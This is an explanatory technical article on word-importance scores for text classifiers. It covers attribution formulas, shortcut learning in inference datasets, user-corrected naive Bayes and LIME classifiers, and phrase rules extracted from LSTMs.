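# Using word-importance scores to debug neural language models, extract rules and find weaknesses

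## What word-importance scores are and how people inspect them

A word-importance score is a number that represents how much one input word contributed to one output of a language model. Most researchers call it an attribution. For example, a model that classifies film reviews might label "a dull plot, superbly acted" as positive. A scoring method would then assign a number to each of the five words, perhaps a large positive one to "superbly" and a negative one to "dull". People view the scores as a ranked list or as a heat map, which marks high-scoring words with colour. Since about 2009, researchers have used these scores to see what a text model relies on, describe its behaviour as rules, find inputs on which it fails, and repair it.

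They need such a tool because reading a model's contents doesn't show how it reaches its answers. People can read the rules in a handwritten program, such as "if the question begins with *when*, look for a date", but a neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything on its own.

### From words to probabilities

A text model first replaces each word with a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) built a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic and is small enough to follow from start to finish. Its word vectors come from a separate program, which goes through a large body of text and adjusts the vectors until the average of the neighbouring words' vectors predicts the word in the middle. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar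 vectors. A post then becomes a table of numbers with one column for each word.

The network slides a set of small detectors along this table. Each detector takes a few adjacent words, multiplies their numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network keeps only each detector's highest value in the post. For each topic, it then multiplies these values by another set of weights and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so a topic k with score sₖ has probability pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). With only two topics, scores of 2 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

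The large language models of 2026 have far more layers and combine words differently, but they also turn pieces of text into vectors, vectors into scores and scores into probabilities. Their classes are the possible next pieces of text.

The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples with known answers and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. This procedure doesn't depend on why an answer is right, so the model will come to rely more on any cue that helps predict it.

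### What test accuracy can hide

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. They create the training and test sets by randomly splitting one pool of examples, so the same cues appear in both. A model can therefore score well by using a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position and not shape. Rules based on position, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons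 are smaller) would all have done well on the original test pictures, so accuracy alone could not have shown which one the network had learned.

The best-known case in text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. For SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The workers had apparently used shortcuts, such as putting in "no" or "nobody" to contradict a caption, or adding a purpose ("to catch a stick") to write something merely possible, as the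 sample answer in their instructions did.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those that this classifier got right (easy) and those that it got wrong (hard). The best of three full models, which did receive the premises, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is still far above chance, so the model used more than the cues, but the overall score overstated its ability.

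In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models answer "true" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule usually works, but it fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Four models, including BERT, which was then state of the art, scored high on the ordinary test. On items where the rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%.

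Those models are outdated, but the cues still appear in newer work. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the exercise on inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers, and classifiers given only the hypotheses again reached high accuracy. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest indicators of contradiction for such a classifier were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The paper also describes a training method that gives less weight to examples that can be solved from the cues alone. Leaving the method out lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, but the test set is full of the same cues, so it is poorly suited to revealing a larger difference.

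Many researchers call the result of such training a bug, as software engineers would, but they use the word in different ways. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses it for contamination in learning or prediction that leads to wrong outputs or to associations that cause errors. Here, "fault" means a learned behaviour that makes a model err, or makes it right for a reason that will fail on other inputs, so a shortcut in the data is a fault only if a model has learned it.

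Gururangan and colleagues explain why the data is hard to clean. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those. Some cues also reflect valid inferences. For example, a dog is an animal, so the word "animal" in a hypothesis about a dog deserves some weight. Developers therefore need to know how a particular model uses a particular word, which they can examine with word-importance scores.

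### Formulas for scoring a word

F is the output of interest, such as the probability of "positive", and x₁ to xₙ are the input words. A word's contribution to F has to be measured against a comparison input, called the baseline, x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause are implicitly comparing it with the absence of that cause. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline with all the word vectors set to zero. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. Their baseline was an empty question with the image left in place, because they wanted to score only the words.

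The cheapest method is gradient times input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The formula, gradient times input, comes from linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a linear model the gradient is the weight, so the product is exactly what an input adds to the total. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, so the product is only an approximation. Each word is represented by a vector, so in practice its score is the sum of the products for all the vector's components.

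Occlusion needs no calculus:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Occlusion scores a word by removing or masking it, running the model again and taking the difference in output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with models that rate film reviews and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct label. A negative score means that the model would have done better without the word. For example, "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is strong praise, and their model rated it more accurately once "bonehead" was removed. Occlusion requires an extra run of the model for every word.

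Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects gradients on the way from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual text at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The formula averages the gradient over all the blends and multiplies the average by the distance from the baseline to the text. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps.

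LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input, and several other methods are also widely used. Shapley values average the change that a word causes when it is added to the input, over all the orders in which the words could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought them together with several rival methods. Many networks compute attention weights to mix the vectors of different words, and people often read these weights as importance scores, although a word can also influence the output by other routes. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and passes it back layer by layer, splitting it at each step roughly in proportion to what each unit contributed, so that the total stays the same. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016)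 was the first paper to apply it to text.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients based on properties they think any such method should have. Two of these matter most for finding faults. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline, and any input the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.

These theorems don't determine a single set of scores, because the sum comes out right for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, and different paths divide the same total differently. Symmetry singles out the straight line, which gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function. The points along the line are also unusual inputs for a text model, since a vector halfway between the all-zero baseline and "superb" is not a word. Sundararajan and colleagues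 concede that even the baseline is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, which makes zero a natural limit of unimportance.

### Two words of praise

Suppose a review model has just two inputs, x₁ for the word "brilliant" and x₂ for the word "superb". Each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and either word is enough for a positive verdict. The function

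F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

does the job. It is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both.

A review that contains both words is the point (1, 1). The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, which are both 0 at this point, so gradient times input gives each word a score of 0. Removing "brilliant" leaves the output unchanged at F(0, 1) = 1, and so does removing "superb", so occlusion also gives both words 0, even though they are the only two that matter.

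Integrated gradients start from (0, 0) and move along the points (α, α). The gradient for x₁ at such a point is 1 − α, which starts at 1 and shrinks to 0. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and since x₁ travelled a distance of 1, "brilliant" scores 0.5. By symmetry so does "superb". The two add up to 1, which is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), as the theorem requires. (A sum over 20 steps in place of the integral gives 0.475 each, 5% short of the right total, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and taking more steps if it is off.)

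Neural networks can have the same problem as the toy function. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to more than 1. Beyond that point, the gradients are zero. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output either. The problem is likely to occur in real text too, because reviewers who like a film tend to praise it more than once.

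None of the methods is wrong here, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures whether the verdict would change if this word alone were removed, and it would not. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the word's vector. Integrated gradients divide the difference between the model's outputs for this review and an empty one among the words. People misread the scores when they confuse these measurements. The zeros do not mean that the model ignores praise, and the 0.5 does not mean that deleting the word would cut the probability by half.

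Integrated gradients can also be the less informative choice. Changing one number in the function gives F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the words is present and 0 otherwise, roughly the way two negations cancel. For the input (1, 1), the gradient along the path is 1 − 2α for each word. It is positive for the first half of the path and negative for the second, so each word scores 0. Removing either word would raise the output from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives both words −1. Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in an informal summary, that influential inputs always receive some attribution.

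| Function and input | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word suffices; only "brilliant" present | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either word suffices; both present | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Exactly one word needed; both present | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide credit among inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and the baseline at zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

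### The inspection loop

A word-importance score measures only what its scoring method defines, so careful users treat it as a lead to check. They score the words of some inputs and use the scores to form a hypothesis about what the model relies on. They then run a counterfactual test, in which they change the suspected word, keep the rest of the input the same, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They wait for the result before they write a rule, build a test case or repair the model.

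Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the model's answer was "very", which was correct. Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high importance scores, which suggested that the answer did not depend on "symmetrical". To test this, they kept the same image and asked how spherical the bricks were, and then how fast the bricks were speaking. The answer was "very" both times.

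Both the score and the test are needed here. A low score alone could have been another case like the two praise words, where a word matters but a neighbouring word has the same effect. The test alone would have been slow, because a question has many words, each with countless substitutes, and someone has to choose which to try. The test also has limits. A question about speaking bricks has no right answer, so an unchanged "very" shows that the model is insensitive to the word, but proving an error would require a sensible question with a different correct answer. If the output does change, the reason may be only that the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about altered images, and it also applies to altered sentences that no longer make sense.

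The next step depends on the user's goal. Sundararajan and colleagues scored the words of questions given to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores revealed a usable rule ("total number" calls for a numeric answer) and a faulty one ("charles" calls for yes or no). McCoy and colleagues built test cases for suspected rules, which they drew from the training data and the design of the models rather than from word scores. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the fault.

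Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the repair route as a loop of three steps: people receive explanations of the model, they give feedback, and the developers use the feedback to update the model, once or repeatedly. The loop has no counterfactual test between the explanation and the repair, which saves time but means that a misleading score can lead directly to a misguided repair.

### Local and global

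All the formulas above are local, meaning they explain one input at a time. A high score for "not" in one sentence doesn't establish that the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction in general. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, and the obvious way to get one from local scores is to average them. Li and colleagues did this for every word in their film reviews. Erasing "greatest" had an average effect of 9.5 in their strongest network and 0.7 in their weakest, so the strongest network depended on the word far more. Averaging can hide opposite effects, because a word that pushes the output up in half of its sentences and down in the other half can average to zero.

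Of the 15 debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compare, 13 showed people local explanations, and three of those also showed global ones. Local explanations take a lot of reading because someone must go through them input by input, and choosing which inputs to examine is itself a problem. Global explanations are quicker to read but can be too coarse to reveal less obvious faults.

### Faithful and plausible

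Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of word-importance scores that earlier work had often treated as one. Scores are faithful if they reflect what the model used, and plausible if they look sensible to a person. To show that a heat map can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlights looked reasonable, and it would be right, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

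From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This makes it harder to find faults with a heat map, where the reader is looking for something odd, such as "charles" as the mark of a yes/no question. The oddity reveals something about the model if the scores are faithful, but otherwise it is noise from the scoring method, and the reader can't tell which by looking at the heat map.

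Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims that can be tested. Erasing the words with the highest scores should change the output, and erasing those with the lowest should leave it unchanged. They note that such tests usually assume that words contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. The two words of praise violate it, so the verdict on a method depends on how the test is designed. Erasing either word alone changes nothing, which makes the 0.5 from integrated gradients look wrong. Erasing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, which makes the zeros from occlusion look wrong.

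They advise researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful in general, because someone will always find a counterexample to a general claim. Six years later, researchers still had no agreed way to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the available substitutes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

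## Correcting simple text classifiers by marking words, 2009 to 2016

Much of the early work on repairing classifiers through their word scores used email. A program that files messages into folders has to learn each person's folders from a few examples, and only that person knows what belongs where. The few programs that took corrections at the time let users say that a message was in the wrong folder, but not why. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) let 13 people without a computer science background explain their corrections.

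The participants read printed emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. Each printout showed a predicted folder and a reason for it, which was a rule, a similar message or a list of words. The lists contained up to five words that counted most for the folder and up to five that counted most against it. The words that counted against the folder confused people, and nobody commented on them favorably. Participants could write anything on the printouts. Of their 331 comments, 53% were about which words the program should use and another 12% were about how much weight a word deserved. They disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time. Going by where the mailbox's owner had filed the messages, they were right to disagree in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%.

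Stumpf and colleagues first turned this advice into constraints on the classifier, removing words that participants rejected and forcing the weights of promoted words to be positive. On 371 new emails, these classifiers were about 5% less accurate on average than one trained only on the corrected folders. Participants often named words that the model already relied on, such as "enron" for the folder Enron News, and some constraints made the model's other parameters worse.

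The second attempt, user co-training, did better. The researchers built an extra classifier from the words each participant had linked to each folder, used it to help label unsorted messages, and added the messages labelled with most confidence to the training data. With the advice on word lists, this beat learning from corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 participants. But user co-training combines the user's opinion of a word with what the model has learned about it, and in later tests people found it frustrating when the program seemed to "disobey" them. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) therefore let users change the model's numbers directly.

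### Why naive Bayes was easy to correct

They could do this because their classifier was naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message that could belong to either of two folders, A and B, one common version calculates the odds

Pr(A | message) / Pr(B | message) = Pr(A)/Pr(B) × ∏ₙ [Pr(wₙ | A) / Pr(wₙ | B)]^fₙ

Pr(A) is the share of training messages in folder A, Pr(wₙ | A) is the probability of word n in that folder, and fₙ is the number of times word n occurs in the message. If "canadian" is twice as likely in messages about hockey as in messages about baseball, each occurrence doubles the odds of hockey, whatever the other words are. If the folders are the same size and there is no other evidence, the probability of hockey is 67% after one "canadian" and 80% after two.

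Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term for each word. These terms are word-importance scores, and they are faithful by construction because the classifier computes its answer only from them and the sizes of the folders. Kulesza and colleagues call the words and their weights "a complete representation of the assistant's logic".

Their program displayed a slider for each word and folder. A user who rarely saw "please" in messages from the Systems group could drag its slider down, and the program immediately recalculated every prediction in the inbox. But the model used about 6,000 words, so moving one slider often made little difference.

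*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a slightly different mechanism, used in a program called EluciDebug. Naive Bayes estimates Pr(wₙ | A), the probability of word wₙ in folder A, by counting how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, adding a small number (usually 1) so that no probability is zero, and dividing by the total for all words. EluciDebug let users raise the added number by dragging a bar. Suppose the hockey and baseball folders each have a total of about 1,000, and "puck" has occurred once in hockey and never in baseball. Adding 1 gives counts of 2 and 1, so the word doubles the odds of hockey. If the user raises the added number for hockey to 7, the counts become 8 and 1, and the word multiplies the odds by about 8. The program raises the added number further as the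 real count grows, so that new training messages don't gradually weaken the correction.

### The principles of 2015

Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug around two sets of principles, one for explanations and one for corrections. Explanations should be sound, meaning they don't present the model as simpler than it is, and complete, meaning they include everything the model uses, but they shouldn't overwhelm the reader. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and to undo them, because well-meant changes can make predictions worse. The program should always act on a correction and show its effects, even small ones.

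The more complete an explanation is, the longer it tends to be. If a model uses 10,000 words, a list of its ten strongest is short but incomplete. EluciDebug avoided this problem by using a smaller model, which started with only the ten most informative words. It showed users all ten and let them add others.

In the test, 77 people had 30 minutes to teach the program to separate posts about hockey from posts about baseball, starting from five labelled examples of each. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages to online discussion groups. Forty participants saw the explanations and could edit words as well as label posts, while the other 37 could only label. On average, those with explanations added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, including most of the original ten, and labelled 47 posts, while the other group labelled 182. Their classifiers reached an average F1, a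 score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses posts or misfiles them, of 0.85, against 0.77 for labelling alone. Each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the other group.

The advantage depended on the small vocabulary. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled posts, the labelling group had the higher F1, 0.94 against 0.87. This comparison used only the labels, 182 posts against 47, and left out the word corrections, so it doesn't show how much the corrections would have added to a model with the full vocabulary. Keeping the model small enough to display made it perform much worse, since the labelling group's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.94 without the limit.

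Participants who had seen explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of why the program would file a message in a certain folder. About three quarters of the gain came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But these participants could see a chart of the important words during the test, so the result partly measures whether they could read the chart. Few people in either group understood that the size of a folder also mattered, although EluciDebug displayed this too.

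### LIME, step by step

Most classifiers don't have a short list of word weights to put on display. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work for any of them. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the classifier's outputs. For a given text it proceeds as follows:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each, sometimes a few and sometimes most of them.
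2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records f(z), the probability of the class in question for copy z.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original text x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the two texts, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. It selects a small number of words, K, with Lasso, a type of regression that sets most weights to zero. It then fits a weighted sum g of these words to the classifier's outputs by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².
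5. It reports the weights in this sum as the scores of the K words.

LIME's explanations are neither sound nor complete by the 2015 standards, because they describe a complicated classifier as a simple sum and show only K words. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this, arguing that no explanation short of the full model can be completely faithful, but that a useful one should at least match the model's behaviour near the text being explained.

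The scores depend on how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed. In the previous section's example, either "brilliant" or "superb" is enough for a positive verdict, and here the fitted sum also includes a constant. If the four possible copies (both words, only "brilliant", only "superb", neither) have equal weight, each word scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients. If the copies with one word missing count half as much as the full review, and the copy with neither word a tenth as much, each word scores only 0.2. As the weight of the copy with neither word approaches zero, the scores approach zero too, which is the score occlusion gives.

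Because the deletions are random, two runs can also produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers for book and DVD reviews. They limited the classifiers to using at most ten words from each review so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. Classifiers this simple are the easiest case for LIME because it fits a short weighted sum.

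### Choosing the classifier that will generalise

Ribeiro and colleagues used the 20 Newsgroups posts about Christianity and atheism for their two text experiments with people. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, separated the two topics with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's scores suggested that it did so for poor reasons, since words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", ranked high. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Even without the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters.

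To measure how well a classifier would work on text from other sources, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. They then trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on the new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

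A developer who looked only at the usual test would have picked the wrong one.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each judge saw six posts, with up to six scored words from each classifier shown side by side. The judge then decided which classifier would do better in the real world. The judges were in four groups of 100. Two groups saw scores from LIME, and the other two saw words from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. In each pair, one group saw random posts, and the other saw posts that the researchers' procedure had selected to cover as many of the important words as possible without repetition.

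All four groups were good at picking the better classifier, and the workers who saw LIME scores for selected posts did best. The choice was fairly easy, because the two classifiers differed in the sort of word that looks out of place in a list about religion. No group judged the posts without word scores, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still didn't notice the problems with the data.

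### Three rounds of removing words

In the other experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten scored words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the model separately for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. More than one round makes sense because a retrained model can switch to another shortcut, as this one did from headers to names.

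Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know the pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people needed just under 11 minutes in total to produce a classifier that generalised much better. Workers removed about 200 words when they saw selected posts and 157 when they saw random ones, and the selected posts also led to better classifiers. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

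Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar correct models, though it may just reflect a shared idea of which words relate to religion. That shared idea was enough here, but the workers would presumably also have agreed to delete a useful word that looked irrelevant.

The repair was simple because the classifier, like naive Bayes, used a bag of words, which records the words in a text and ignores their order. Deleting a word from such a model's vocabulary permanently removes that word's influence. This doesn't fix faults that involve more than individual words. The inference models that took "The doctor was paid by the actor" to mean that the doctor paid the actor were ignoring word order, and removing "doctor" would not have helped them. Researchers also adapted this kind of repair to neural networks, but only two of the 15 debugging studies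 that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared in 2021 used pretrained language models such as BERT.

The datasets also suited this kind of correction. Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, where anyone can see that the word "Posting" is unrelated to a person's religion. It is much harder to object to "no" as a sign of contradiction, even though crowd workers' habits had turned it into a shortcut. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also point to tasks that laypeople do badly, such as spotting fake reviews or identifying a text's author. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has no good way of deciding which words a classifier should ignore.

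## Turning word scores into rules, from 2017

A bag-of-words classifier such as naive Bayes gives a word the same weight in every text, so a list of its words and weights describes the whole model. In a neural network, a word's score depends on the words around it. For example, "bad" may count against a film in one review but in its favour in another, where it follows "not". A general description of the network therefore has to state patterns that hold across many texts. From 2017, several groups of researchers tried to write these patterns as rules short enough to read.

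### One factor per word

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, studied the LSTM, a type of network that was then a standard part of language software. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory, which is a vector, after each word:

cⱼ = fⱼcⱼ₋₁ + uⱼ

Here cⱼ is the memory after word j, and uⱼ is the new content the network adds when it reads that word. The forget gate fⱼ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old memory entry the network keeps. After the last word, n, the network applies tanh to the memory, which squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the result by the output gate oₙ, another list of numbers between 0 and 1, and by a set of weights Wₖ for each class k. This gives the class scores, which softmax turns into probabilities.

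The memory starts at zero, so the final value of tanh(cₙ) is the sum of the changes made along the way, one for each word. The exponential of a sum is a product, which means that the quantity softmax works with splits into one factor per word:

exp(scoreₖ) = βₖ₁ × βₖ₂ × … × βₖₙ, where βₖⱼ = exp(Wₖ · oₙ[tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁)])

A factor of 1 means the word has no effect on class k. A factor of 2 doubles the evidence for the class, and 0.5 halves it. Naive Bayes also multiplies one factor per word, but its factors are fixed, while the LSTM's vary from text to text.

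These factors were high for many irrelevant words, partly because an LSTM can write something into its memory and erase it a few words later. Murdoch and Szlam's second version accounts for this by calculating how much of each word's contribution remains at the end of the text. For word j, this remainder is eⱼ = uⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × … × fₙ, and the remainders add up to the final memory cₙ. The new factor uses the same formula as the old one, but replaces cⱼ with the running total e₁ + … + eⱼ.

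To see the difference, suppose the memory is a single number, the output gate and the class weight are both 1, and the text has two words. The network writes 1 into its memory at the first word. At the second word, it adds nothing and its forget gate is 0.1, so the memory ends at 0.1. The simple factors are 2.14 for the first word and 0.52 for the second. The forget-gate factors are 1.10 and 1.00. Both pairs multiply to 1.10, so both splits are exact, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either.

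The second pair looks more sensible because almost nothing of the first word remains at the end. But it gives the second word no credit for erasing the first, even though the total would have been 2.14 without the second word. If an LSTM discards earlier praise when it reaches "but", the forget-gate factors could make "but" look irrelevant.

### From factors to a list of phrases

To get from single texts to general patterns, Murdoch and Szlam looked for phrases of one to five words that consistently favour one class. They multiply the factors of a phrase's words each time the phrase occurs, average the products over all occurrences, and divide the average for one class by the average for the other:

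S₁(phrase) = average product for class 1 / average product for class 2

The score for class 2 is 1/S₁. The larger of the two is the phrase's overall score and determines its class.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose "hidden gem" occurs in three restaurant reviews, with these factors for "hidden" and "gem":

| Review | Factors for positive | Product | Factors for negative | Product |
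|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 and 2.0 | 2.40 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.4 and 1.5 | 2.10 | 0.8 and 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.0 and 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.0 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 2.00 | | 0.60 |

The phrase scores 2.00 / 0.60 = 3.33 for positive and 0.30 for negative, so it goes on the list as a positive phrase with a score of 3.33.

There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so Murdoch and Szlam consider only strings of consecutive words whose factors all exceed 1.1 for some class. In the example, "hidden gem" is a candidate because it meets this condition in reviews A and B. It does not meet it in review C, where "hidden" has a factor of 1.0, but that review still counts in the average.

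The scored phrases, sorted from highest to lowest, form a classifier. It searches a text for each phrase in order and returns the class of the first one it finds. The top phrases for positive Yelp reviews included "definitely come back again." and "hidden gem", and those for negative reviews included "worst customer service ever" and "not worth the money". People can read such a list and immediately see why it gave a certain answer.

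### How accurate the lists were

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on three datasets. The Yelp dataset has 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing, with an average length of about 160 words. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 6,920 single sentences from film reviews for training and 1,821 for testing. WikiMovies has about 100,000 questions about films, each with relevant Wikipedia articles that contain the answer.

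The method is slightly different for WikiMovies. The LSTM reads the question and then the articles, and estimates how likely each name or other candidate answer is to be correct. The phrases must end at the candidate, and a placeholder can stand for any name, which produces patterns such as "written by [name]" and "that stars [name]". The rule-based system answers with the candidate that matches the highest-ranked pattern.

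They also built lists from a third kind of score, the length of the gradient with respect to a word's vector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from forget-gate factors | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from simple factors | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

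The forget-gate factors gave the best lists on Yelp and WikiMovies. Murdoch and Szlam write that these factors equalled or beat the simple ones on both sentiment datasets, but on the Stanford sentences they were 1.2 points worse, a difference of about 22 sentences. Murdoch and Szlam attribute the larger differences on Yelp to its long reviews, which offer more chances for an irrelevant word to get a high score. That would also explain why the forget gates matter less in a single sentence, which leaves less time for forgetting.

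On WikiMovies, the results varied with the type of question. On questions about a film's director, the LSTM was right 88% of the time and the three lists 86%, 85% and 45%. Articles name the director in a few standard ways, which suits fixed phrases. On questions about genre, the LSTM's accuracy was 72% and the lists' were 65%, 42% and 21%. Some patterns also contained memorised answers, such as "starring Ben Affleck", which was among the top patterns for questions about actors.

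### Accuracy is not agreement

Murdoch and Szlam present the lists as approximations of the LSTM and describe the 5.8-point gap on WikiMovies as the approximation's error. But every figure in the table compares a method's answers with the correct ones. They did not report how often a list and the LSTM gave the same answer, which is what matters if the list is supposed to describe the LSTM.

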